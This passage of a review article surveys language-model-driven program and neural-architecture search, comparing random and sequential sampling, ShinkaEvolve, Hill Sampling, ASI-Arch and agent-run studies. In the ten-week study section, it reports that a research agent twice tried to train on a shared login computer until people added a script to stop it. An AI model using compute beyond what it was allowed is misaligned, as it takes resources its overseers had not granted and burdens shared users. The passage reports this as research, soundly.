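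- Random sampling sends the model the same request again and again and keeps the best program. No answer influences any other.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then shows the model three random ones that ran without errors and asks for 20 more, for ten rounds before starting afresh. It doesn't favour programs with better scores.

| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
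|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
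| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

AlphaEvolve is in the table for reference only, since it probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. Against ShinkaEvolve, random sampling won on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. The word "competitive" in the paper's title therefore fits sequential sampling better than random sampling.

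The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a few of these results might change with a second run. To make the comparison fairer, they adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour and had help with the runs from Robert Lange, the first author of the ShinkaEvolve paper.

Results on other kinds of tasks varied. On ten optimisation tasks with 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Ten machine-learning competitions were the closest of these tasks to designing a network. Random sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on only two of them, while sequential sampling did so on six. Programs written in one go almost never ran in the competitions, so the researchers had to add a step in which the model repaired its own errors.

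### Hints and a better formulation

ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem gives the best known result, suggests circles of different sizes, and names a suitable optimisation package. With this expert advice, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known packing in all three runs. When Gideoni and colleagues replaced the prompt with one that contained almost no expert knowledge, ShinkaEvolve reached that packing in one of three runs.

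With only six runs, the difference could be chance. If the advice made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with the advice would be among those four one time in five. The same advice made the two simple methods slightly worse, with sums of 2.626 for random sampling and 2.621 for sequential sampling. The researchers suspect the advice was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. In an earlier version of the study, random sampling did find the best packing after they gave it a different aid, a function that calculates the largest possible radii exactly.

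Gideoni and colleagues have better evidence that the formulation of a problem matters. The uncertainty inequality concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform (its breakdown into frequencies) can both stop being negative. AlphaEvolve and the three methods in the study all searched for a few coefficients of a formula from an older mathematical paper, and lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the formula to avoid numerical errors and allowed it four more terms. All three methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This gain was roughly twenty times the first, and it came from a change that people made outside the search.

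Making a space smaller had the opposite effect. When the researchers capped each circle's radius at 0.1, all three methods got stuck at the same sum, 2.514. The best packings use radii of up to about 0.13.

### Keeping the best program

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, object that the simple baselines don't consistently surpass both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and that the baselines do worse on the three problems in the paper. Their alternative is random sampling with a memory of the best program so far. In each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well.

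On circle packing, Hill Sampling reached 2.635983 after 14 rounds of 512 edits, beating the previous published record in the eighth decimal place. On Erdős' minimum overlap, it reached 0.38090, better than AlphaEvolve and both of Gideoni's baselines. But on sums and differences of sets, its best score was 1.1095, below the 1.1237 that Gideoni and colleagues got from random sampling. Even on the two problems where Hill Sampling did better, the comparison is loose, because it used smaller models and far more attempts, about 7,000 for the circles and 36,000 for the Erdős problem.

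Beck and colleagues also compared the methods directly, using the same models and the same number of attempts. Their version of random sampling edits a fixed starting program each time instead of writing from scratch. On the circles, only variants of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. On the Erdős problem, random sampling had a high average, but none of its runs matched the best Hill Sampling run. On the sets, the methods did not differ significantly, and every method's best run ended at the same score.

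That shared limit probably came from the starting program, which looked for sets of whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and can include numbers in the millions. The researchers removed the program, told the model roughly what a good set looks like, switched to another model and gave each attempt more time. The score rose from 96% of AlphaEvolve's to 99%. They changed several things at once, but the result fits what Gideoni and colleagues found when they reformulated a problem. The two groups also agree that most of the added components are unnecessary. Beck and colleagues tried archives of good programs, separate populations and rules for keeping the programs diverse, and none of these improved on Hill Sampling. The groups disagree mainly about whether a search should build on its best result, and it seems that it should on the circles and the Erdős problem.

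### The guidance inside a random draw

Procedures called "random" contain very different amounts of guidance. When a program picks a cell from the DARTS space at random, only the choice of the next design is left to chance. People have already made the other five decisions that steer a search, and made them so well that all 214 random cells produced networks with over 96% accuracy.

Random picks can fail much more often in a carefully designed space. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) looked for error-correcting codes, which protect the data in a quantum computer. In one algebraic family they constructed, about 10% of the random picks they checked were valid codes. At that rate, 29 draws would give a 95% chance of at least one valid code, though not necessarily a useful one.

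Random sampling from a trained language model has no list of permitted designs. The model could in principle write any program, but it mostly writes programs like those that people have written. The program behind Hill Sampling's circle record starts from many different layouts and improves them with simulated annealing and a standard optimiser, both invented by people. Each draw is independent of the others, but all of them rely on what the model learned from people's programs. People also wrote the request and the checker, which further guide the search.

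A program that picks each character at random from the 95 on a keyboard has about one chance in 4 × 10<sup>39</sup> of typing a particular line of 20 characters. Many different lines might do the same job, but a useful program needs dozens of lines that work together. Even AutoML-Zero started with ready-made mathematical operations rather than random characters.

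## How do language-model agents design architectures?

A language model writes working code often enough to make searching among programs practical. The model writes an architecture as code, and a search program trains the network the code describes. The network's score then guides the next attempt.

### What changes when the design is a program

In the DARTS space, every connection carries one of seven operations, so changing a cell means swapping an operation or moving a connection. Now suppose that the design is a short program. One of its layers computes a result $a$ from nearby text and a result $b$ from distant text, and adds the two. A language model could replace the addition with

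$$g\,a + (1-g)\,b, \qquad g = \sigma(w \cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $w$ is a new set of weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Engineers call this component a gate. If one input gives a $g$ of 0.9, nine tenths of the mixture comes from nearby text, and another input might give 0.2. Nobody had to list gates as an option beforehand, and the next edit could add a third source or remove the gate.

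This freedom also allows programs that crash or need far too much memory, whereas every cell in the DARTS space runs. A program can also leak the answer during training and evaluation. A language model is trained to predict the next word, and a careless edit may let it use that word to make the prediction, which produces an excellent score and a useless network. Weight sharing is impractical because two arbitrary programs have few parts in common, so each candidate needs its own training run.

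### From EvoPrompting to AlphaEvolve

EvoPrompting (Chen, Dohan and So, 2023) was an early search of this type. It kept the evolutionary loop but had a language model write the code changes, which Real and colleagues had made at random. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) lists EvoPrompting's error on CIFAR-10 as 6.89%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS. Part of the gap is probably because EvoPrompting worked within the designs of an existing benchmark.

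Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied code evolution to mathematical problems. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi et al., 2026) credits it with algorithms for combinatorial problems that beat those designed by people. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, improved a method of multiplying matrices for the first time in 56 years. It also improved data-centre scheduling and the FlashAttention kernel, the low-level code that computes attention on a GPU.

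The last two matter for training AI, but neither is a new architecture. A faster kernel performs the same computation in less time. Xu and colleagues point out that such tasks suit this kind of search because each change is small and the feedback is immediate. Testing an architecture, by contrast, can take hours.

### Edit, train for five minutes, keep or revert

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a system called autoresearch that keeps the training short. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, describes its three ingredients as one file that the agent may change, one measurable score, and a fixed time limit per experiment. The model and its training process take up just 630 lines of code. Karpathy also wrote a plain text file that tells the agent what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop. One round goes as follows:

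1. The agent looks at the code and the earlier results, and edits the code.
2. The program trains a small language model for five minutes.
3. It measures the model's bits per byte on text held back from training. A model that always gives the correct next byte a probability of 1/2 scores 1, and one that gives it 1/4 scores 2, so lower is better.
4. If the score has improved, the edit stays and the next round builds on it. Otherwise the program restores the previous version.

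The agent ran 700 experiments in about two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time it took to reach the quality of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. Testing the changes on a larger model mattered because the agent's five-minute runs favour changes that help early in training, and some of those might do harm later. Tobias Lütke, who runs the software company Shopify, reported a 19% gain from 37 overnight experiments on his own model, though only his company's data support this.

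Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of automated methods that includes architecture search. He replied that the older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. The agent can do these things, but Karpathy himself says that without more specific instructions it mostly tunes numerical settings, which older methods also do.

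In a second round, Karpathy gave the agent one line of advice telling it to look for ideas in a project where people compete to train a similar model quickly. This led the agent to move from adjusting settings to changing the architecture. Its changes included a gate and a connection that skips layers, and the training time fell further, to 1.65 hours.

### ASI-Arch and the problem it worked on

ASI-Arch searches for architectures from the start. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to improve DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention.

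Standard attention compares each token with all earlier ones. A text of 2,048 tokens requires about 2.1 million comparisons, and doubling the text roughly quadruples them. Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a memory of fixed size, a table of numbers $S$, so the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the text. For each token, the network computes a key $k$ (where to store something), a value $v$ (what to store) and a query $q$ (what to look up). DeltaNet then updates the memory and reads from it:

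$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{output}_t = S_t\,q_t.$$

The product $S_{t-1}k_t$ is the value the memory currently holds for this key, and the bracket is the difference between that value and the new one. The number $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to correct. When $\beta_t$ is 1 and the key has length 1, the new value completely replaces the old one. Because the memory never grows, a long text eventually overwrites information the network still has to use, so much research on linear attention is about what to keep.

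ASI-Arch used two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, in a loop of several modules:

1. The Researcher draws one parent from the ten best designs so far and four more examples from those ranked 11 to 50. It writes a new attention layer as code, along with a motivation for it.
2. Two checks follow. One compares the motivation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects mere variations. The other looks for errors in the code, for excessive cost and for leaks from later tokens.
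3. The Engineer trains a network of 20 million parameters with the new layer. If the code crashes, a debugging agent gets the error log and repairs it. A monitor stops any run that is more than twice as slow as DeltaNet.
4. The Analyzer compares the result with those of the parent and other close relatives, and writes down what probably helped or hurt.

An Experience Repository stores all of this. It also includes what Xu and colleagues call the cognition base, about 150 entries distilled from some 100 human-written papers on linear attention. Each entry describes a situation, an algorithm that suits it, and the historical context. The system searches these entries using the Analyzer's description of a design's weaknesses and gives the three closest matches to the Researcher for the next round.

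Xu and colleagues say that ASI-Arch removes the fixed search space of earlier methods. It doesn't choose from a list of parts, but the instructions to the Researcher still limit what it can design. The new layer must use less computation than standard attention, accept the same inputs and return the same outputs as DeltaNet, and keep DeltaNet's width and number of attention heads. People also fixed the network's depth at eight layers. The search can therefore rewrite this one layer within those limits, but it can't reorganise the model around it.

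### The fitness formula

To rank designs, ASI-Arch combines three scores:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{3}\Big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{judge}\Big].$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are a design's improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark accuracy, each passed through a sigmoid. The last term comes from a language model that scores the design from 1 to 10 for simplicity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. The formula rescales this score to between 0 and 1. A design that matches DeltaNet gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0.44, so its fitness is 0.48.

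Because the sigmoid flattens out, further gains in loss and accuracy count for less, and the judge's opinion counts for relatively more. Xu and colleagues intended this flattening to stop any one measure from dominating. They also fixed the judge's scale with two human designs, giving DeltaNet a 5 and its successor Gated DeltaNet a 10. As a result, even a design more elegant than anything people have made could not score higher than Gated DeltaNet on this term.

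Another rule discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that it leaks. This is sensible because leaks are much more common than breakthroughs, but the rule would also discard a real breakthrough.

### From 1,773 experiments to five models

The search tested many designs cheaply and then a few of them more thoroughly:

| Stage | Designs | Test |
|---|---|---|
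| Exploration | 1,773 | 20 million parameters, 1 billion tokens |
| Better than DeltaNet on the scores and in the judge's view | 1,350 | The same |
| Selected for a larger test | About 150 | 340 million parameters, 1 billion tokens |
| "State of the art" at that size | 105 | The same |
| Final comparison | 5 | 1.3 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens |

Exploration took about 10,000 GPU-hours, and the whole project took about 20,000 (roughly 830 GPU-days). Three quarters of the designs beat DeltaNet in the small test, which suggests that DeltaNet was easy to beat at that size.

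Results at 20 million parameters were also only a rough guide to results at 340 million. Of the 105 designs, the one that did best at 20 million beat Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points at that size but by only 1.28 at 340 million. The design that did best at 340 million beat Gated DeltaNet by 2.48 points, after leading it by only 0.43 at 20 million.

The final comparison used eight accuracy tests that had guided the search and six new ones. The last column shows the gain in average accuracy over all 14, in percentage points.

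| Model | Tests used in the search | New tests | All 14 tests | Gain over DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | −0.58 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | +0.34 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | +0.97 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | +0.75 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 | +0.57 |
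| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 | +0.44 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | +0.07 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the best AI design gained 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, a leading human design from a related family. This comparison is between the best of five AI designs and a single human one. The five AI designs gained 0.56 points on average, still more than Mamba2.

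On the new tests, the five gain 0.29 points on average, compared with 0.77 on the tests that guided the search, so some of the improvement is probably specific to those earlier tests. FusionGatedFIRNet beats DeltaNet on three of the new tests and loses on the other three. The differences are small, and a single test can shift the average considerably. One set of yes-or-no questions accounts for 0.47 of the 0.58 points that Gated DeltaNet lost.

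All five designs extend DeltaNet by adding parallel paths, such as one for nearby text, and using gates to control the mixture. Most of the designs use a softmax, as DARTS does, so one path's share can grow only if the others' combined share shrinks. Unlike in DARTS, the shares change with the input. FusionGatedFIRNet instead gives each path its own sigmoid gate, so several paths can be fully open at once.

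The extra paths make the models slower. At 1.3 billion parameters, DeltaNet trains on 5,063 tokens per second and the five new models on 3,426 to 4,168. They also need 42% to 99% more memory. In the time the new models take to train on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could train on 18 to 22 billion. Every model in the accuracy comparison trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison doesn't show which model would be best with the same amount of computation.

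The ideas seem to work outside DeltaNet. ASI-Arch summarised the 105 designs as general rules and used those rules to rewrite three other linear-time models at 340 million parameters. GLA, the weakest of the three, gained 2.05 points, while Mamba2 gained 0.35 and HGRN2 0.14.

### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues had a language model trace each component of every design to the human papers in the cognition base, the system's own earlier experiments, or the model's originality.

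| Designs | Human papers | Own experiments | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,773 | 51.7% | 38.2% | 10.1% |
| The 105 selected | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |

Human papers were the largest source of ideas for both the selected designs and the rest. The selected designs relied somewhat more on the system's own results and less on original ideas. They also mostly used gates and convolutions, while mechanisms borrowed from physics appeared mainly in designs that were not selected.

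The percentages reflect a language model's judgment of where each component came from, which may be wrong. The models behind ASI-Arch were probably trained on many of the same papers, so even an "original" component may have come from one of those papers. The higher share for experiments also doesn't prove that learning from them caused the success. As a search goes on, it has more results to draw on and better parent architectures to start from, so the share attributed to experiments and the quality of the designs rise together.

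Xu and colleagues tested ASI-Evolve, a more general successor to ASI-Arch, with either the cognition base or the Analyzer removed, but only on circle packing. They ran each version three times. Without the cognition base's human literature, the search stayed at low scores for a long time, then jumped and kept improving. Without the Analyzer, it started well but soon levelled off, although some runs still reached the best known result. On this problem, the human papers mainly saved time, and the analysis of results kept the search improving. Architecture search could differ, since each experiment takes far more compute and a slow start may use up the budget.

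A language model can select the papers instead of people. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compile a second base from human-written papers that it found online. Over the first 120 results, the best score was 2.55 out of 3, compared with 2.52 and 2.43 in two runs with the original base, so the model's selection worked about as well.

One experiment compared the whole ASI-Arch pipeline with OpenEvolve, an open system for evolving programs, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-Arch lowered the training loss by 6.4% relative to DeltaNet, while OpenEvolve lowered it by 0.9%. Some of ASI-Arch's advantage comes from having more working designs to choose from, since it produced about 45 valid designs (37.4% of attempts) and OpenEvolve produced about 10 (8.3%).

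### A straight line of discoveries

The number of "state-of-the-art" designs rises almost linearly with the number of experiments, reaching 105. Xu and colleagues conclude that more computation reliably yields more discoveries, with "no saturation in sight".

The line shows that passing designs were still turning up after 1,773 experiments, but not that the designs kept getting better, because the passing standard stayed the same. A search that learned nothing and drew at random from a fixed pool in which 6% of designs pass would also find about 105 in 1,773 draws, and its count would also rise in a straight line. But it would set a new record score only about eight times on average. A count of successes therefore can't distinguish such a search from one that builds on its results, but a graph of the best score over time could help.

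The total of 105 also depends on how many designs the researchers chose to test. Of the 1,350 that passed the first stage, they did not test about 1,200 at 340 million parameters. With a larger budget, they would probably have found more.

Many of the discoveries are also closely related. More than a dozen of the 105 have names starting with "FusionGate", and about 78% of those found after experiment 900 descend directly from a design found before that experiment. Xu and colleagues see this as a broad search over strong earlier results. It could equally mean that the search found one good idea early and then produced variations on it.

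The average loss and benchmark scores of the 50 best designs kept improving after experiment 900, when the fitness score had begun to level off, which is some evidence of real progress. But the average of the top 50 also tends to improve in a random search as more designs are tested. A fair test would run random sampling from the same language models for 1,773 experiments and compare the two curves.

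### The "AlphaGo moment"

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its 37th move in one game became famous because experts at first thought it was a mistake. The abstract compared the new architectures to that move. It also presented ASI-Arch as the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research, and claimed the first "scaling law" for scientific discovery, based on the straight line.

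The paper spread quickly online, and sceptical readers found its title and abstract absurdly boastful. One suspected that the designs all performed about equally well and that the "state-of-the-art" ones had just been lucky. The current version has a more sober title, and its abstract no longer mentions AlphaGo or superintelligence.

The figure of 0.97 comes from the best of five models, so it could partly reflect luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the group's results, because the researchers selected the five after smaller tests and then trained them afresh at 1.3 billion parameters. Any luck in the earlier runs would not carry over. All five still beat DeltaNet on the overall average, and four beat Mamba2. The evidence supports a small, useful improvement to one component, made by recombining known techniques, but not a discovery comparable to AlphaGo's move 37.

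### ASI-Evolve and "blind evolution"

Xu and colleagues extended the method to training data and learning algorithms with ASI-Evolve. Its architecture results are those of ASI-Arch. The final models have identical scores in both papers, but the reported amount of training text is 15 billion tokens in one and 100 billion in the other.

To improve training data, the system wrote rules for cleaning a large collection of web text. Models trained on the cleaned text scored 3.96 points higher on average over 18 tests. Nearly 90% of that gain came from four multiple-choice tests on which the comparison model had done little better than guessing. The models may have learned facts from the cleaner text, or just how to answer multiple-choice questions. In 300 rounds of work on learning algorithms, the system produced ten candidates that beat a standard method in small tests, and three of them kept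 that advantage in a larger model.

Xu and colleagues describe ASI-Arch as working "without human intervention". Xu Weixian, the lead author of both the ASI-Arch and ASI-Evolve papers, described ASI-Evolve differently in an interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, quoted in New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*: "We don't pursue 'blind evolution' without human guidance". He said people always supply the purpose and core ideas of an experiment, and the AI explores quickly in the direction they set.

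Both descriptions can be true, because people can set a loop's aim, supply its knowledge and prepare its test, then let it run without intervening. The interview better describes what these systems have demonstrated.

### Starting from an empty root

ASI-Arch modified an existing network, DeltaNet, whereas EvoTreeNAD, from September 2026, starts without one. Yu and colleagues applied it to image classification. One language model, the Idea Agent, proposes a complete network or a change to an earlier one, and another, the Code Agent, implements it. The system keeps every design in a family tree and chooses which branch to continue.

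The obvious rules for choosing a branch can mislead. Suppose three families of designs have earned these rewards:

| Family | Rewards | Average | Best | Average of the top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.95, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Averaging all the rewards in each family favours B, which has never produced anything outstanding, because A's failures lower its average. Comparing the best single rewards favours C, whose high reward may have been luck. EvoTreeNAD averages only the top fraction of rewards in each family, which favours A in this example. It repeats the choice from the root in every round, so it can return to a branch it had neglected.

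Yu and colleagues compared this rule with three others on CIFAR-10. They ran each rule three times, with 100 designs per run, and used the same language model and the same training for the finalists for all four rules.

| Strategy | Accuracy in three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A new design from scratch every time | 96.94%, 96.59%, 96.60% | 96.71% |
| Always continue from the best new variant | 96.34%, 96.92%, 97.06% | 96.77% |
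| Family tree, average of all rewards | 96.81%, 95.66%, 96.49% | 96.32% |
| EvoTreeNAD | 97.39%, 97.26%, 97.11% | 97.25% |

The first row is random sampling from a language model. Two of the more elaborate strategies barely beat it or did worse, while EvoTreeNAD made about a sixth fewer errors, and its worst run was better than the best run of any other strategy. If all four strategies were equally good, the chance that one chosen in advance would take the top three of twelve places would be 1 in 220. This is better evidence for learning from earlier designs than ASI-Arch's straight line, though it covers only one small task.

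Longer runs of up to 300 designs found a network with an error of 2.05% in 0.63 GPU-days. That is lower than the error of any earlier search in Yu and colleagues' comparison, but those networks used other training recipes, and Yang and colleagues got an even lower error by training a random DARTS cell with an elaborate recipe.

People still fixed the task, the data, the test and the training recipe. Yu and colleagues also hid the dataset names from the agents to make it harder for them to recall published solutions. The image size and number of classes probably still give a good hint. The Idea Agent in the most successful run was GPT-4.1, which would have learned what good image networks look like in training and could use that knowledge without recognizing CIFAR-10.

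## What happens when agents direct the research themselves?

In ASI-Arch and EvoTreeNAD, language models wrote the designs, but people had decided how the search would move from one design to the next. In four studies from the second half of 2026, agents made more of those decisions, such as what to investigate and when to give up on an idea.

### One agent, ten weeks

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave a single language model every job in an architecture search. It chose each change, edited the code or settings, submitted the training run, read the result and logged it. Over ten weeks it ran about 100 experiments, one at a time, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. Each experiment changed one thing, which the agent then kept or reverted, as in Karpathy's autoresearch.

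The agent had to improve an unusual image network. Attention in an image transformer normally compares different places in the picture, but in this network it could compare only channels, which are the features the network computes, such as edges or colours. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this restriction partly because most published recipes don't fit it, so the agent couldn't simply copy one.

| Stage | Pictures | Changes kept | Best accuracy, start to end |
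|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 15 of 42 | 69.67% to 95.10% |
| 1b, with access to papers | CIFAR-10 | 8 of 21 | 95.10% to 96.59% |
| 2, with a larger network | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 32% | 81.34% to 83.37% |
| 3 | ImageNet | 2 of 18 | 77.65% to 77.91% |

Within stage 1, the agent kept four of its first six changes (67%), five of the next seven (71%), and then only six of the next 29 (21%). The average gain per successful change fell from 5.71 percentage points to 0.32 and then 0.17. The agent still made plausible proposals, but few helped, so the search had saturated. Four of the last six successes gained 0.10 points or less, which is smaller than the average effect of retraining a design in the DARTS space, so some of them may have been luck.

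The agent's first experiment produced 79.5% of its total gain on CIFAR-10. The agent added a feedforward layer, a small fully connected network, after each attention step, and accuracy rose by 21.41 points. Transformers normally have these layers, so the size of the gain mostly reflects how weak the starting network was. The log lists the addition as a change of settings rather than code, so the agent probably switched on an option the program already had.

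The agent got past the first plateau after people gave it access to papers and code collections, told it to base its ideas on them, and explicitly allowed it to change the code. The share of experiments that changed code rather than settings rose from 5% to 76%. The average gain per success didn't rise, but the search found new kinds of improvement, such as extra training signals for the middle layers. Because the permissions and instructions changed together, nobody can tell how much the papers contributed.

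Several settings that the agent had tuned on CIFAR-10 then turned out to be wrong for the larger network on CIFAR-100:

| Training technique | On CIFAR-10 | On CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup, which blends training pictures together | Removing it gained 0.68 points | Adding it gained 0.77 points |
| Label smoothing, which makes the target answers slightly less certain | Removing it gained 0.13 points | Adding it gained 0.30 points |
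| Drop-path, which skips random layers during training | Removing it gained 0.46 points | Removing it lost 0.60 points |

The agent carried the old settings over and rechecked them only after people told it to. Network size, the number of classes and parts of the test changed at once, so the reversals may not be due to size alone. Whatever the cause, a log entry such as "removing mixup helps" is misleading without the conditions under which it was true.

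### Why keep-or-revert climbs hills

If $x_t$ is the current best design, $x'$ the same design with one change, and $s$ the measured accuracy, the agent's rule was

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x' & \text{if } s(x') > s(x_t), \\ x_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is hill-climbing. Someone who walks through fog and only steps upwards will reach the top of a hill, but it may not be the highest one. Suppose the current network has an accuracy of 95.0%. A new attention layer alone gives 94.6%, a higher learning rate alone gives 94.8%, and the two together would give 95.7%. Under this rule, the agent rejects each change separately and never tests the combination. Testing every pair isn't practical, because 50 possible changes make 1,225 pairs, which would take about four months at 2.5 hours each, the median length of a run in this study.

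In stage 3, the agent adapted a published method that computes attention in a compressed form. This raised accuracy by 0.26 points but made the network about a fifth larger. The next five experiments were all variations on that method, and all failed. During these experiments, the agent seemed to notice the problem. It repeatedly mentioned the saturation in its notes and in one proposed to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation.

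Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this partly to the workflow. Writing "pivot" in the log didn't change how the next experiment would be judged. A new kind of layer would have to beat a carefully tuned network on its first attempt, while a small variation had a fair chance of gaining a few hundredths of a point. The agent also couldn't keep and improve a second design alongside the first, as evolutionary search does with its population.

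Safdar and Saadeldin attribute some of the agent's habits to the model rather than the workflow, though this is their reading of one log and not the result of a controlled test. After a bold idea failed, the agent proposed cautious ones for several rounds, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It also kept returning to a few well-known papers. When it finally tried a structurally different layer, the run crashed at the start. The agent fixed the problem without help, but the new layer didn't improve the network, and the researchers ended the project.

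### What people did during the ten weeks

The study lists nine interventions. The right-hand column relates them to the six decisions that steer a search.

| When | What people did | Decision affected |
|---|---|---|
| Start of stage 1 | Wrote the research question, restrictions, budget and working procedure | Aim, search space, test, budget |
| During stage 1 | Told the agent to stop after submitting a job instead of checking the queue | None (a repair) |
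| Before stage 1b | Gave access to papers, required ideas to refer to them, allowed code changes | Search space, proposals |
| Before stage 2 | Allowed a larger network, chose harder data, told the agent to retune its settings | Budget, test, change of direction |
| During stage 2 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural changes | Change of direction |
| During stage 2 | Made the agent reread its full log and introduced a summary of its findings | Proposals, indirectly |
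| Before stage 3 | Required bold ideas and a novelty check, and suggested five directions | Proposals, change of direction |
| Start of stage 3 | Switched to ImageNet, with a short test and a long one | Test |
| End of stage 3 | Stopped the project | Change of direction |

The agent's ideas in stage 3 included adaptations of all five suggested directions. The appendix also mentions repairs outside this list, including a script that stopped the agent from training on a shared login computer, which it had tried to do twice. Someone watched over the agent for one to two hours a day while it was active.

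According to Safdar and Saadeldin, people made only strategic decisions and the agent made all the tactical ones. That description is fair, but it means the agent directed the research only within each stage. The study followed one agent on one problem, and no human researcher worked on the same problem for comparison. In a second run, the agent could have plateaued at a different point or found a way past the plateau.

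### A language model that builds the search space

In AgentNAS, introduced earlier, a language model builds the search space, but people laid down that a conventional search then takes over.

Jeong and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks, from classifying satellite pictures to detecting heart problems. On 11 of them, it beat the published results they compared it with. For seven of the tasks, they hid the subject from the language model. It could still inspect the data, but it correctly identified only one subject, chess. This makes it less likely that the model was simply recalling published solutions.

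The language model found good designs quickly and then stopped improving. Jeong and colleagues think this is because each proposal is close to a fresh sample, so the model never systematically tests which parts work well together. For the next 160 tests, they compared using more designs from the language model with running a conventional search through the space it had built. Switching to the conventional search gave better results for several combinations of task and model.

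They repeated the full procedure ten times on six tasks. The conventional search reliably improved the result on three of the six. On the Spherical task, which uses pictures projected onto a sphere, it lowered the average error from 47.4% to 45.2%. In the single run behind the main results, the error had fallen from 45.1% to 38.7%, nearly three times as large a gain. Someone who saw only that run would greatly overestimate how much the conventional search contributes.

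Random search also worked far better in the spaces the model built than in einspace. On CIFARTile, where each image is a grid of four smaller ones, it had an error of 11.3% with 160 designs from the model's space, compared with 69.1% with 1,000 designs from einspace. Building a space cost about $2 per task in language-model fees.

Jeong and colleagues tried five models. All of them could design a competitive first network, but not all could build a useful search space from it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, repeatedly failed to turn one of its networks into a search space that passed the automatic checks. Qwen3.6, an open model, designed better first networks than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two tasks, but some of the alternative parts it wrote were defective. Searching its spaces made the results worse on five of six tasks.

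Even a search space that works can leave out important options. For a task about fluid flow, the alternatives that Sonnet wrote for the most important layers all kept the same central operation, so the search could not replace it. Claude Opus 4.6 included a simpler operation, and the search selected it and improved the network. A language model can therefore restrict a search just as the people who designed the early cell spaces did.

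### A team of sixteen

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid early plateaus by having 16 agents work on the same problem. All were copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but each had a document of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as data compression, computer memory or tracking uncertain signals. Each agent kept private notes and could read a shared record of every proposal and result.

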